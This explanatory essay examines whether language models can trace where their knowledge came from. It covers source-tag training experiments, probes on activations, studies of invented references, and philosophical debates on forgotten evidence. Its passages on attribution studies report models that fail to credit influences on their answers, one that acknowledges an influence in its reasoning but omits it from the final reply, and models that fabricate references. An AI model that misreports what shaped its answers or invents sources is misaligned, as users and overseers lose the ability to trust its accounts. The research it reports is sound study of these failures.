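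Identifying one document among 3.87 billion takes 32 bits, because 2³¹ is too small and 2³² is about 4.3 billion. If the model stored a single fact from each document along with the document's number, the numbers alone would take up about 124 billion bits, which is more than all the weights have.

The calculation rules out a complete copy of the corpus and a complete index to it, but a model could still store some texts in full, because the 29 bits are an average and training divides the space very unevenly. A famous speech that recurs thousands of times may be in the weights almost word for word, while most web pages leave nothing recognisable. Programs can compress English text considerably because it is repetitive, but not to anywhere near 0.019 bits per token.

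A model could still have room for some sources. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight in a form that the models could use to answer questions. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Each of their biographies contained about 48 bits of information besides the person's name. If we ignore the names, such a model could store about 290 million biographies, or about 175 million if each came with a 32-bit document number. A developer who cared about sources could accept that 40% reduction. The name of a website would take up much less space than a document number, because there are far fewer websites than documents. Limited capacity therefore explains why a model can't keep every source, but the missing addresses and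 the training objective better explain why it keeps hardly any.

### Training with source marks left in

Researchers have added source marks to training text to see what changes. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used meaningless marks in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first circulated in 2023. They took Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, and trained it further on material about famous people, drawn from a set of 4,000 people with six questions each. They replaced the names with random strings, so a training question might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "Queen".

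Other training documents supplied definitions, such as that xyz is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the unreliable tag always named the wrong person. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, all of them correct, without any questions. A third of these definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag and a third a tag new to the model. The tag was the only clue to which definitions deserved more weight. In later tests, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 runs, each with new strings and tags.

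The model also learned some of the content marked with the unreliable tag. In the first round of training, a wrong definition made its answers slightly worse than no definition, even though the training questions contradicted it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model linked the string to the wrong name simply because they occurred together.

In another version, the tags were right only some of the time. The model ignored them when they were right half the time. At 95%, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training text showed which definitions were true.

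The way training updates the model may explain how a tag could have this effect. Before training on a set of new definitions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient from each one with the gradients from questions about the same person. The two pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so a step that helps the model predict such a definition also moves its answers to the related questions in the right direction. It is less clear why the gradients line up this way. The researchers suspect that a known side effect of training in small batches is involved. The tag's effect did disappear with very large batches, but so did much of the model's ability to answer the questions, which makes the test hard to interpret.

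They also looked for the tag inside the model. They trained a simple classifier to work out which tag the definition of "xyz" had carried, using the model's internal activity while it processed a question about xyz. The classifier failed for definitions in the usual order (tag, string, person), even though the tag had influenced how much the model learned. It succeeded for definitions that put the string before the tag. This fits the way models train, because a model only predicts what comes next, so it learns to produce the tag when it processes xyz only if the tag comes after xyz in the text.

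The experiment used toy data, and one result is still unexplained. The model did better with the tag that was new to it than with the reliable one on the most direct question, which asked for the name behind a string.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a larger benefit in 2024, also with invented text. Seven eighths of their training text was junk: biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The rest was useful biographies, with each fact repeated 100 times. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored per weight by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of 2, and it disappeared when they also raised the repetitions to 300. They gave the model no indication that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li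 compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that developers add domain names to all their training text.

Gao and colleagues tried this on real web pages in 2025. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. For the last 10%, they used plain text so that the model would also work without domains. The table gives average scores on ten standard question sets for models with 1.6 billion weights. All of them trained on 160 billion tokens except the one in the second row.

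| What came before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Nothing, but 240 billion tokens of text | 56.7 |
| The site's domain, then plain text at the end | 56.7 |
| A random code for each site, then plain text at the end | 56.7 |
| A short topic label written by another model, then plain text at the end | 56.6 |
| The site's domain all the way through | 50.3 |

The model trained with domain names matched one trained on 50% more text, so it needed a third less text. Random codes worked just as well as the real names, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together. Topic labels did almost as well, although they don't identify the source. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on English text, and offer only tentative explanations for the gain.

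The domains also affected the model's answers after training. The model got 60.9% of commonsense questions right when the researchers put factmonster.com, a trivia site, in front of them, and 53.6% when they used the address of the message board 4chan. So the weights still held some connection between addresses and kinds of text, even after the plain-text phase.

This falls short of being able to name a source. Gao and colleagues computed the penalty only over the document and not over the address, because including the address slightly hurt the scores. Their model was therefore trained to predict text from a site, but not a site from text. In principle, you can use Bayes' rule to infer the site. Suppose the model gives the sentence about 31 kilograms a probability of 0.02 after the magazine's address and 0.005 after a newspaper's. If the two sites have equal amounts of text in the corpus,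 the odds are 4 to 1 that the sentence came from the magazine. If the newspaper has ten times as much, the odds become 2 to 5, and the newspaper is the better guess. Either way, you get only a guess about the site, which can't distinguish the article that introduced the figure from a later one that copied it. Source-aware training, the 2024 method for teaching models to cite their pretraining documents, puts an identifier after each document, so the model has to predict it.

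## What a model can still tell about where its knowledge came from

Training strips away most sources, but a model may keep some trace of how it learned a fact, such as whether that happened early or late in training. A model that could tell it had learned the bread figure late in training still couldn't name the magazine, but it would have one clue about the source.

### Early or late in training

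Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for this clue in *Fresh in Memory*. They fine-tuned (trained further) Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when someone was born. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model couldn't use anything it had learned earlier. They then divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, with five passes through each.

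They then used probes to look for traces of this order. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. The model itself stays unchanged. The usual kind of probe takes the activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and gives the probability that the text has some property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Training on labelled examples sets the probe's weights w and bias b. With only two activations, 2 and 1, and with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0, the sum would be 1 and the probability 0.73. If a probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

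Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model what each random string meant, recorded the activations, and trained probes to tell which of two training stages the string came from. On strings not used to train the probes, they distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. As a check, the researchers trained a model on all the groups mixed together from the start, and the probes did no better than chance.

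The signal seems to reflect how fresh the material is. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group's activations moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, and extra passes through a group moved its activations further in the same direction. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late strings on several measures of confidence and activation size, the probes lost little accuracy at most positions in the text, which suggests that the model's greater confidence about recent material doesn't fully explain the signal.

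To test whether the model itself could use the signal, the researchers took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer which stage a string came from. It was right for 79.8% of the strings left out of the fine-tuning. Even after 30 more training passes through all six groups shuffled together, probes could still tell the first group from the last 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that training doesn't erase the distinction because the distinction doesn't interfere with it.

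A separate test gave a weaker result that matters more for tracing a claim. The researchers put every person in two stages, with different questions about them in each. A probe for when the model had seen a particular question was only about 60% accurate, and mixed training then removed even that signal. The activations held a fairly durable record of when the model had last seen information about a person, but almost none of when it had seen a particular statement about that person.

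These were small models, and the experiment tested deliberate stages of fine-tuning, not pretraining documents. A figure repeated on hundreds of pages throughout the corpus has no single date to recover. Even a perfect answer to "first or second half of training?" would supply only one of the 32 bits needed to identify a document among Olmo 3's 3.87 billion. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a model that is right 90% of the time supplies about half a bit, and one that is right 63% of the time supplies about a twentieth of a bit. The signal could be more useful where a developer adds new claims to a finished model in one batch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wonder whether a model that had identified one such claim could then recognise the others.

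### From the prompt or from the weights

Researchers can more easily check whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights, because they control the prompt. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built examples in which only one of the two could have supplied the answer. They picked out names in Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to produce it from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in and deleted a different one. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

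They repeated this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and trained probes on the activations. The best probes scored 0.96 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both kinds of answer and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording helped predict the answer, but much less than the activations did.

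The probes also reached at least 94% accuracy on two standard sets of questions without further training. One set comes with paragraphs that contain the answers and the other has no paragraphs, so a probe could do well just by detecting a paragraph. To test this, Boer and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights. But when the irrelevant paragraph happened to contain the right answer word for word, the score fell to 0.72. Telling recalled answers from those taken from a paragraph has some practical use, because models made up to about 70% more errors when they drew on an irrelevant paragraph for something they should have recalled.

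A user has no probe and can only ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge*, in which a model labels its own answer "context" or "knowledge", considers three ways the model could arrive at the label. It might check whether the answer is in the document, compare the answer with the knowledge in its weights, or read some state left over from the moment it answered.

To decide between these, the researchers edited the model's *key-value cache*, the intermediate results that a model saves for each token and uses to process later ones. The saved results for a question therefore depend on the document before it, even when the question's wording is the same. The researchers used 155 facts and four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

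In one test, a model instructed to follow relevant documents read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". Before asking for the source of the answer, the researchers deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with a sentence about Canada. None of the four models changed any of its source labels, although the models could quote the new sentence when asked. If a model had gone back to check the document, its label should have changed.

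The next test used two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", once with a supporting document and once from its weights. The researchers copied the saved results for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. Every time, the label matched the run the results came from. Since the answer was still "Paris", a model that only compared it with stored knowledge should have kept its original label. The results favour the third explanation, though the first two processes could still contribute to the state that the model later reads.

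The researchers also calculated the average difference between the saved results in the two situations. In the two smaller models, adding or subtracting this difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of the labels, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the same change while the models were still answering also switched 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's from the document's claim to the remembered one.

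The researchers kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected label before any editing, so the 100% figures do not measure how often models label their answers correctly. The researchers also had to decide what counts as the right label. When a model reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris", the expected label is "context", even though the same model gives that answer without the document.

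In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard, under which a model should credit information only if its answer depends on it. They asked models trivia questions that included a suggested answer from the user, and each model had to end its reply by naming what it had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. If the suggested answer came up at most once in those four replies, they counted the suggestion as having influenced the model. If it came up three or four times, they concluded that the model would have given that answer anyway.

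Eleven leading models did poorly. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their success rates on suggestions that mattered and suggestions that did not, ranged from 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions but also 23% of those that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.66.

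Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on the models' own replies, rewriting only the last line so that it credited a piece of information if and only if removing it would have changed the answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When one model was trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. A model can evidently have usable information about where an answer came from without including it in the reply.

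### Invented references

When a claim comes from a model's weights, the only source a user can ask for is a document in the training corpus, and the model often replies with a reference. In 2023 the researchers Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely invented, and many of these attached real authors' names to titles that don't exist.

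Later models still produce invalid references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, nearly all released in 2025, for reference lists in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references they collected were invalid. The rate ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent. It also rose with the supposed publication date, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for 2025. Older papers have had more time to appear in other papers' reference lists, and many papers from 2025 came out after the models' training data ended.

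In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Across 24,518 replies, 55.4% of the references matched no paper in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their replies were correct in every detail. The tasks were quite different from those given to GPT-4 in 2023, so these results don't show that the new models are worse than GPT-4 was then.

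Many references to real papers contained errors too:

| Model | Replies naming a real paper, with a working identifier | Of these, authors correct | All replies correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

When a model named a real paper, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%. The author list was right only about half the time, and the wrong lists typically had the correct first author followed by invented names. Some replies paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as a study of fat tissue with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Storage limits may explain part of this pattern. An eight-digit identifier with unpredictable digits takes about 27 bits to store, and Olmo 3 7B has an average of 29 bits per document. A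 journal's name, like a website's, takes far fewer bits, and the topic of a passage often narrows it down.

Most models answered almost every time. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% of the requests, replying that it could not supply reliable details. It also invented references least often, in 10.2% of all replies, but that is about 21% of the replies in which it gave a reference.

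The test is harsh in one respect, because in 50 of the 69 passages Topaz and colleagues had removed a fabricated reference that had been published, so the model had to fill a gap that no real paper had ever filled. The overall results changed little when they adjusted for the mix of passages. They did not check whether the real papers supported the passages. Even a perfect reference does not show where the model learned something, since it may have learned the result from a news story that credited the paper.

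Asking a model whether references are real does not help much. Xu and colleagues showed models 100 references, half of them real, and the models judged 38% of them correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. Repeating the original request is more promising, because real references recurred across runs much more often than invented ones, and famous papers recurred most. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web search still invent references.

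Invented references now reach the published literature, which later models may train on. The same paper cites an audit of three computational linguistics conferences, where the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. A future model could learn from genuine documents that a claim comes from a paper that doesn't exist. Topaz and colleagues saw little sign of this yet, since for passages published with an invented reference, the models usually invented a different one.

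### How far the comparison with people goes

People who can't remember where they learned a fact tend to infer a source from what the fact is about, according to the source monitoring account. A model's invented reference looks like the same kind of guess in much more detail. The woman in the 1984 experiment who "remembered" reading about Henry Fonda's cat allergy in a newspaper named the sort of place where such a fact might appear. A model that attributes a medical claim to a real cardiologist and a suitable journal has also given a typical source. The model need not first look for a memory and weigh its features, as people seem to, because it can write the reference one likely token at a time, like the rest of its answer.

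Models can also mistake their own words for words they were given. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on a task from psychology. The models either received a pair of words or received one word and made up the second. When asked immediately who had supplied the second word, they recognised their own words every time. When asked after a whole series of pairs, they were right about 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 76% and 38%. Since 38% is worse than guessing, the models were leaning towards answering that the word had been given to them. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. The models were fairly small or old by 2026, and the words they were asked about were part of the conversation, so the study doesn't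 bear directly on what models learn in training.

The models resemble the patients less closely in admitting ignorance. The patients in 1984 usually said they had guessed or worked out a fact whose source they couldn't recall, whereas the 26 models in the biomedical study declined only 1.7% of requests. Part of that difference must come from the instructions, which demanded a complete reference. The rate can also vary a good deal between models, as the result for Claude Opus 4.8 shows.

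If you ask Ruth five times where she read about bread, she will remember her first answer and probably repeat it. A model asked in five separate conversations starts afresh each time, so if it names a different source in each one, that is good evidence that it is making them up. Naming the same source every time isn't good evidence that the source is right, because the model could be repeating a false attribution from its training data.

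The comparison fails most clearly at the time of learning. The students in the 1984 experiment learned which experimenter had told them each fact, then forgot some of this within a week. Ruth, too, could presumably have named the magazine while she was reading it. But if a corpus keeps web addresses apart from the text, a model is never given the addresses during training, and no copy of its weights saved at any point could name them.

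This gap comes from the way developers prepare the data, and source-aware training is one attempt to close it. Models can also lose information about how they learned something. For example, the accuracy of the probes for training order fell from over 90% to 63%. This loss is much closer to human forgetting, although what faded was a signal of how recently the model had been trained on a name. In a person, that signal would resemble a feeling that something is familiar from last week, without any memory of the page.

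A reminder can bring back a source that has faded, but not one that was never stored. The reminder in Kelman and Hovland's experiment apparently worked because people still had the connection between the speaker and the talk and needed only a prompt to use it. If a friend tells Ruth that she got the bread figure from the magazine, she may suddenly recall the page, and that memory is some evidence that the friend is right. If a user tells a model the same thing, it may well agree. But if the weights hold no link between the figure and the magazine, the model's agreement adds no evidence beyond the user's word.

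## Whether a belief stays justified after its source is forgotten

Ruth's neighbour learned his bread figure from a careful national survey and then forgot the survey. His belief still looks reasonable, but it is hard to say why, because he can no longer give any evidence for it. Philosophers have argued about this problem of forgotten evidence in people since at least 1979. Beliefs whose evidence has been forgotten are extremely common. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, says, for example, that he believes fainting goats exist but can't recall how he learned it.

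### The two broccoli cases

The best-known version of the problem comes from Alvin Goldman's 1999 paper *Internalism Exposed*. In his example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times* last year and reasonably came to believe in them. She still believes in them but has forgotten where she read about them, and she has since found no evidence that supports or undermines the story. Goldman holds that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it.

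Goldman then supposes that Sally instead read the story in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and has forgotten that source. Everything else about her is the same, including her belief that she learned most of what she remembers in a proper way. Goldman holds that this time her belief in the story is not justified, because she got it from a bad source and nothing has happened since to make up for that.

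The *Times* reader and the *Enquirer* reader are a problem for anyone who thinks that only a person's present mental states can justify her beliefs. That view usually rests on two ideas. Internalists hold that people with the same mental life are equally justified in what they believe. Time-slice theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that only the way things are now bears directly on what someone is justified in believing now, so the past matters only through what it has left behind, such as a memory. The two readers are the same in every present respect, so on these views either both are justified or neither is.

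Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, presents a dilemma for time-slice theorists, who have to find something in the *Times* reader's present mind that justifies her belief. They could choose something special to her case, such as the fact that everybody knows vegetables are healthy. But people have forgotten the evidence for many things that are not common knowledge, and most of those beliefs would then be unjustified. They could instead choose something that accompanies nearly all memories, such as the feeling of remembering, but the *Enquirer* reader has that feeling too, so her belief would also be justified.

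Goldman's verdict on the *Enquirer* reader is open to dispute. He argues that she surely doesn't *know* that broccoli is healthy. But people can be justified in believing something they don't know, as Ruth arguably was before the scandal broke. An internalist can say that the *Enquirer* reader is also justified without knowing.

In a case from Michael Huemer, which Goldman also uses, someone comes to believe something by wishful thinking. The next day he seems to remember it but has no idea how he came to believe it. If seeming to remember something is enough to justify believing it, his belief is now justified, although all that has changed is that a day has passed and he has forgotten how he formed it.

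### Keeping justification and adding it

Philosophers have used "preservationism" for two claims. Frise reserves it for the claim that if a person forms a justified belief and keeps it in memory until some later time, memory makes the belief prima facie justified at that time. A prima facie justified belief is justified overall as long as the person has no defeater for it.

The other claim, which Frise calls *anti-generativism*, is that memory can't add justification. If memory gives a person prima facie justification for believing *p* at time t, she acquired all of it before t, ultimately from a source other than memory, such as perception or another person's word.

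The claim that memory preserves a belief's justification is independent of the claim that memory never generates new justification. Both could be true, or only one, or neither. Anti-generativists, who hold the second claim, can therefore allow that memory sometimes fails to preserve justification, just as a bank account that pays no interest might also lose your deposits.

Preservationism implies that the *Times* reader's belief is justified, but it has no implication for the *Enquirer* reader, whose belief never had any justification. Anti-generativism implies that the *Enquirer* reader gets no justification from memory. She might still get some by reasoning that she usually learns things from decent sources. Goldman accepts both preservationism and anti-generativism, and he doesn't think this reasoning would be enough to justify her belief.

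Frise wrote that nobody had challenged preservationism itself in over forty years. Critics of what they called preservationism were attacking either anti-generativism, the claim that memory cannot add justification, or the claim that an unjustified belief normally stays unjustified for as long as a person keeps it. Huemer, for example, rejected preservationism and anti-generativism together because he thought memory could add justification, but the theory he preferred implies that memory also preserves it.

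### Why reasoning depends on memory

Tyler Burge's argument that memory passes on justification starts from the fact that reasoning takes time. "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory", he writes. Suppose a town official wants to know how much bread her town throws away. She accepts a survey's figure of 31 kilograms per household, looks up the number of households, 10,000, and multiplies. By then she is no longer thinking about the survey. If the figure had lost its support when she stopped thinking about the evidence for it, her answer of 310 tonnes would have no support either. The same would be true of almost anything people work out in more than one step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge concludes that memory holds the support for earlier steps constant while the reasoner carries out later ones.

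In a related argument, Thomas Kelly considers two people who add up the same long column of numbers, one correctly and the other with two mistakes that cancel out. Both end up with the same total and the same feeling of having been careful. Only the one who added correctly seems justified in believing the total, but a time-slice theorist has to treat them alike.

A time-slice theorist could accept this and explain the difference by saying that both people are justified, because both seem to remember adding carefully, but the mistakes prevent the second person from *knowing* the total. Burge's argument is harder to answer, but it is about the minutes that a calculation takes, and extending it to a belief held for decades is a further step. Huemer, for one, thinks justification declines with time because memory has had more chances to go wrong.

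### The reliabilist version

Process reliabilists hold that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that forms or keeps it. They assume that memory is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs from true beliefs, and that a justified belief stays justified if a conditionally reliable process sustains it. Frise points out that these assumptions together entail preservationism, at least in a world where memory works as well as it does in ours.

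The source still matters on this view, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95% of the claims in the *Times* science section and 30% of the health claims in the *Enquirer* are true, and that memory keeps 98% of true beliefs intact. Then about 93% of what the *Times* reader remembers from her paper is true (0.95 × 0.98), compared with about 29% for the *Enquirer* reader, ignoring false beliefs that memory accidentally turns into true ones. Their memories work equally well, but only the *Times* reader's belief was likely to be true when she formed it. Reliabilists can therefore agree with Goldman about both readers.

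All this assumes that memory keeps a belief unchanged. Psychologists generally think that memory selects, expands and recombines what it takes in. If this changes most beliefs, preservationism rarely applies, because people rarely keep the belief they started with. Ruth's "31 kilograms" might become a different belief, "about 30 kilograms". The change might even help, because a vaguer claim is more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of this kind by Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann, who hold that memory can make up for a poorly formed belief by simplifying it, and that the justification for the simplified belief then comes from memory.

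Frise argued in 2021 that reliabilism doesn't clearly distinguish the two broccoli readers either. People often reconstruct a memory when they recall it, and this process is reliable on the whole. If the *Enquirer* reader has kept her belief and also reconstructs it independently, she now believes it partly because of a reliable process. Her belief is then justified under reliabilism, even though it came from a tabloid.

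### Evidence the person still has

In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) defend internalism against Goldman by arguing that a person who has lost her original evidence usually has other evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of someone who believes that a man's name is Fred but can't remember who told him. The believer has reason to think that he usually forms beliefs for good reasons and that his memory is fairly accurate. The belief also strikes him as true when he recalls it, much as things he sees do.

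On this account both broccoli readers are justified. The best argument for accepting this is that if each asked herself whether to keep her belief about broccoli, neither could find a reason that the other lacked, so it would be odd to call only one of them reasonable.

A feeling of remembering can support only the beliefs a person is currently thinking about, which are a tiny fraction of all her beliefs. Conee and Feldman later proposed that being *disposed* to recall something as known can justify believing it, even while the person is asleep or thinking about something else. McGrath and Thomas Senor have asked why such a disposition should count as evidence. Frise doubts there is a clear test for whether someone has such a disposition.

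Teroni thinks that theories based on present reasons fail for remembered facts, and that different kinds of memory judgement need different accounts. Ruth's neighbour remembers a number but no event, so on this view present reasons can't account for his belief.

### Believing as a reason to go on believing

*Epistemic conservatives*, including Gilbert Harman and McGrath, hold that believing something already gives a person a prima facie reason to go on believing it. On this view, Ruth's neighbour may keep believing his figure because he believed it a moment ago and has no reason to drop it, whether or not he can recall the survey or has any feeling of remembering. Preservationism follows, because if any existing belief gives a person such a reason, a justified one does too.

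In the debriefing studies, people went on believing in scores that the experimenters had withdrawn. Harman took this as a sign that people don't normally keep track of their reasons. If justification required keeping track, most of what anyone believes would be unjustified. McGrath defends keeping such beliefs on the ground that giving up a belief for no reason looks unreasonable. He describes memory beliefs that don't rest on other beliefs as "innocent until proven guilty".

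Critics object that conservatives count the same support twice. On this theory, someone who still remembers the survey has both the survey and the fact that she believes the figure as reasons to believe it. But believing what the evidence shows shouldn't make the evidence stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGrath replied that the extra support may make the belief harder to defeat without making it more justified. Ted Poston, another conservative, holds that past belief counts only when a person has no other evidence for or against the claim.

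Conservatives have to accept that the *Enquirer* reader may keep her belief. McGrath's *The justification of memory beliefs* makes this easier to accept by distinguishing historical justification from justification for retaining a belief. One can then hold that she should never have believed the tabloid, but that now that she has forgotten the source, she would be wrong to drop the belief for no reason. Some of the dispute over her is probably about which of these "justified" refers to. That can't be all of it, because Goldman claims that she lacks the kind of justification that knowledge requires.

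### Memory as a source of justification

Jennifer Lackey rejects anti-generativism, the view that memory can preserve a belief's justification but can't create it. In her example, Clifford drives along a freeway with his mind on other things. Later Phoebe asks him whether construction on the freeway has begun. He recalls seeing the construction, and only then comes to believe that it has started. His belief is justified, and it can't have inherited its justification from an earlier belief, because he had no earlier belief about the construction.

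Bernecker replies that Clifford got the reason from what he saw during the drive, and that memory only enabled him to form a belief based on it. If so, memory can produce a justified belief without producing any new reason for it. Huemer and Kourken Michaelian go further than Lackey's example. Huemer thinks that seeming to remember something is itself a new reason to believe it. Michaelian argues that memory creates new content as well as storing old content, and that beliefs in the new content can be justified if the process is reliable.

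Lackey also holds that a person who knows she is generally careful about what she believes has support for a memory whose origin she can't identify. The neighbour would have this support, and so would the *Enquirer* reader if she is usually more careful than she was that day.

### Access to one's reasons

*Access internalists* hold that a belief is justified only if the person can become aware of what justifies it. Their best-known argument is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, or that anyone could. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, because as far as Norman can tell it is no better than a hunch.

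Defenders of the view have adapted the story to memory. Suppose someone asks Ruth's neighbour about bread, and a number comes to him that feels exactly like a guess. He believes it anyway. The number is in fact from the survey, and his memory has kept it perfectly. According to preservationism, his belief is prima facie justified. Many people would call him overconfident, and if they are right, memory can preserve a belief without preserving its justification.

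Access internalists don't require him to remember the survey. He can notice the feeling of remembering, and that could be enough to justify his belief. The view is harder to accept if many memories come without any such feeling or other support, because it would then imply that a large share of what people believe is unjustified. Children also pose a problem for the view. David Annis argued that a child's present mind may not be sophisticated enough to explain why some of her remembered beliefs are justified, in which case the explanation has to lie in how she acquired them.

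### Whether the two readers could be alike

Goldman assumes that the two broccoli readers could end up in the same state of mind, but Sakuragi thinks Goldman's cases hide a difference between them. In Sakuragi's view, a person keeps a belief by maintaining a set of related dispositions, including the disposition to recall it with a feeling of remembering, rather than by simply storing it in memory. He holds that someone who loses all the grounds for a belief usually loses the belief too.

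Sakuragi argues that when a person learned something from good evidence, the dispositions that keep the belief in place are also good grounds for it, even after she has forgotten the evidence. For example, a reader of a serious article might still be able to explain roughly why vegetables are healthy, or notice when a health claim sounds silly. If the *Enquirer* reader lacks these dispositions, a time-slice theorist can agree with Goldman about both readers by pointing to how they differ now.

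Goldman could stipulate that the two readers have all the same dispositions. Sakuragi answers that such a case is unlikely, but this doesn't show that it is impossible, and if it occurred, time-slice theorists would still have to judge both readers the same way. His reply is least convincing for isolated facts, because someone who remembers "31 kilograms" and nothing else about bread has few related dispositions, wherever the number came from.

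### Frise's three dilemmas for preservationism

Frise uses three cases to argue that preservationism is either false or lacks one of the main reasons for accepting it.

In one thought experiment, Smith formed a justified belief some weeks ago and has since forgotten all his evidence. At noon a duplicate of Smith comes into existence, with the same beliefs and the same apparent memories, all of them misleading. If the duplicate's belief isn't justified, then two people with the same mental life differ in justification, although the duplicate has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem, and many, including many reliabilists, want to avoid it. If the duplicate's belief *is* justified, preservationism can't explain why, since he has no past justification to inherit. Preservationists would need a second explanation for him, whereas Conee and Feldman's appeal to a disposition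 to recall would explain both cases.

A preservationist could answer that the duplicate has no stored beliefs, because a person must have consciously held a belief before storing it. Frise replies that memory alters what it stores, so people probably have many stored beliefs that they have never consciously held. He answers reliabilists who would deny that the duplicate is justified by supposing that a benevolent demon created the duplicate by a method that usually produces true beliefs about the past. Even so, the example is very different from ordinary forgetting, and needing a separate explanation for people who have just come into existence seems a minor drawback for preservationism.

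The second case is closer to Ruth's. Brown learned something from a textbook, forgot that it was her source, and now discovers that the textbook is mostly false. If the discovery removes her justification, she can't notice the loss, while a twin who learned the same thing from a different book and hears the same news keeps hers. If the discovery doesn't remove it, Brown is better off for having forgotten, because a person who remembered the source would have to give up the belief. Preservationists disagree about which of these results to accept.

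In the third case, someone asks Black a question whose answer he learned long ago and still believes, but nothing comes to mind. Two men just like him are asked the same question. One recalls the answer vividly and the other only dimly. Frise thinks the man with the dim memory is less justified, because people are usually right to be less confident of what they can barely recall.

Suppose, on a scale of justification, that the man who remembers vividly is at 0.9 and the man who remembers dimly is at 0.7. If Black loses no justification by failing to recall, he stays at 0.9, the same as the man who remembers vividly. He is then more justified than the man who dimly remembered the right answer, which is hard to accept.

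Preservationists have several ways out, and Frise thinks that each has a price:

- Vivid recall might raise justification, so that Black was never at 0.9. But then someone whose belief fell just short of knowledge could come to know it merely by recalling it.
- Dim recall might be a reason for doubt, which lowers the 0.7 man's justification without affecting Black's. But if a dim memory is a reason to doubt one's memory, a blank should be a stronger one.
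- Failing to recall might lower Black's justification because it gives him reason to doubt that he can recall the answer at all. Frise finds this the most promising explanation, but it makes justification depend on a disposition to recall. Conee and Feldman's theory uses that disposition and nothing else, so it is simpler.

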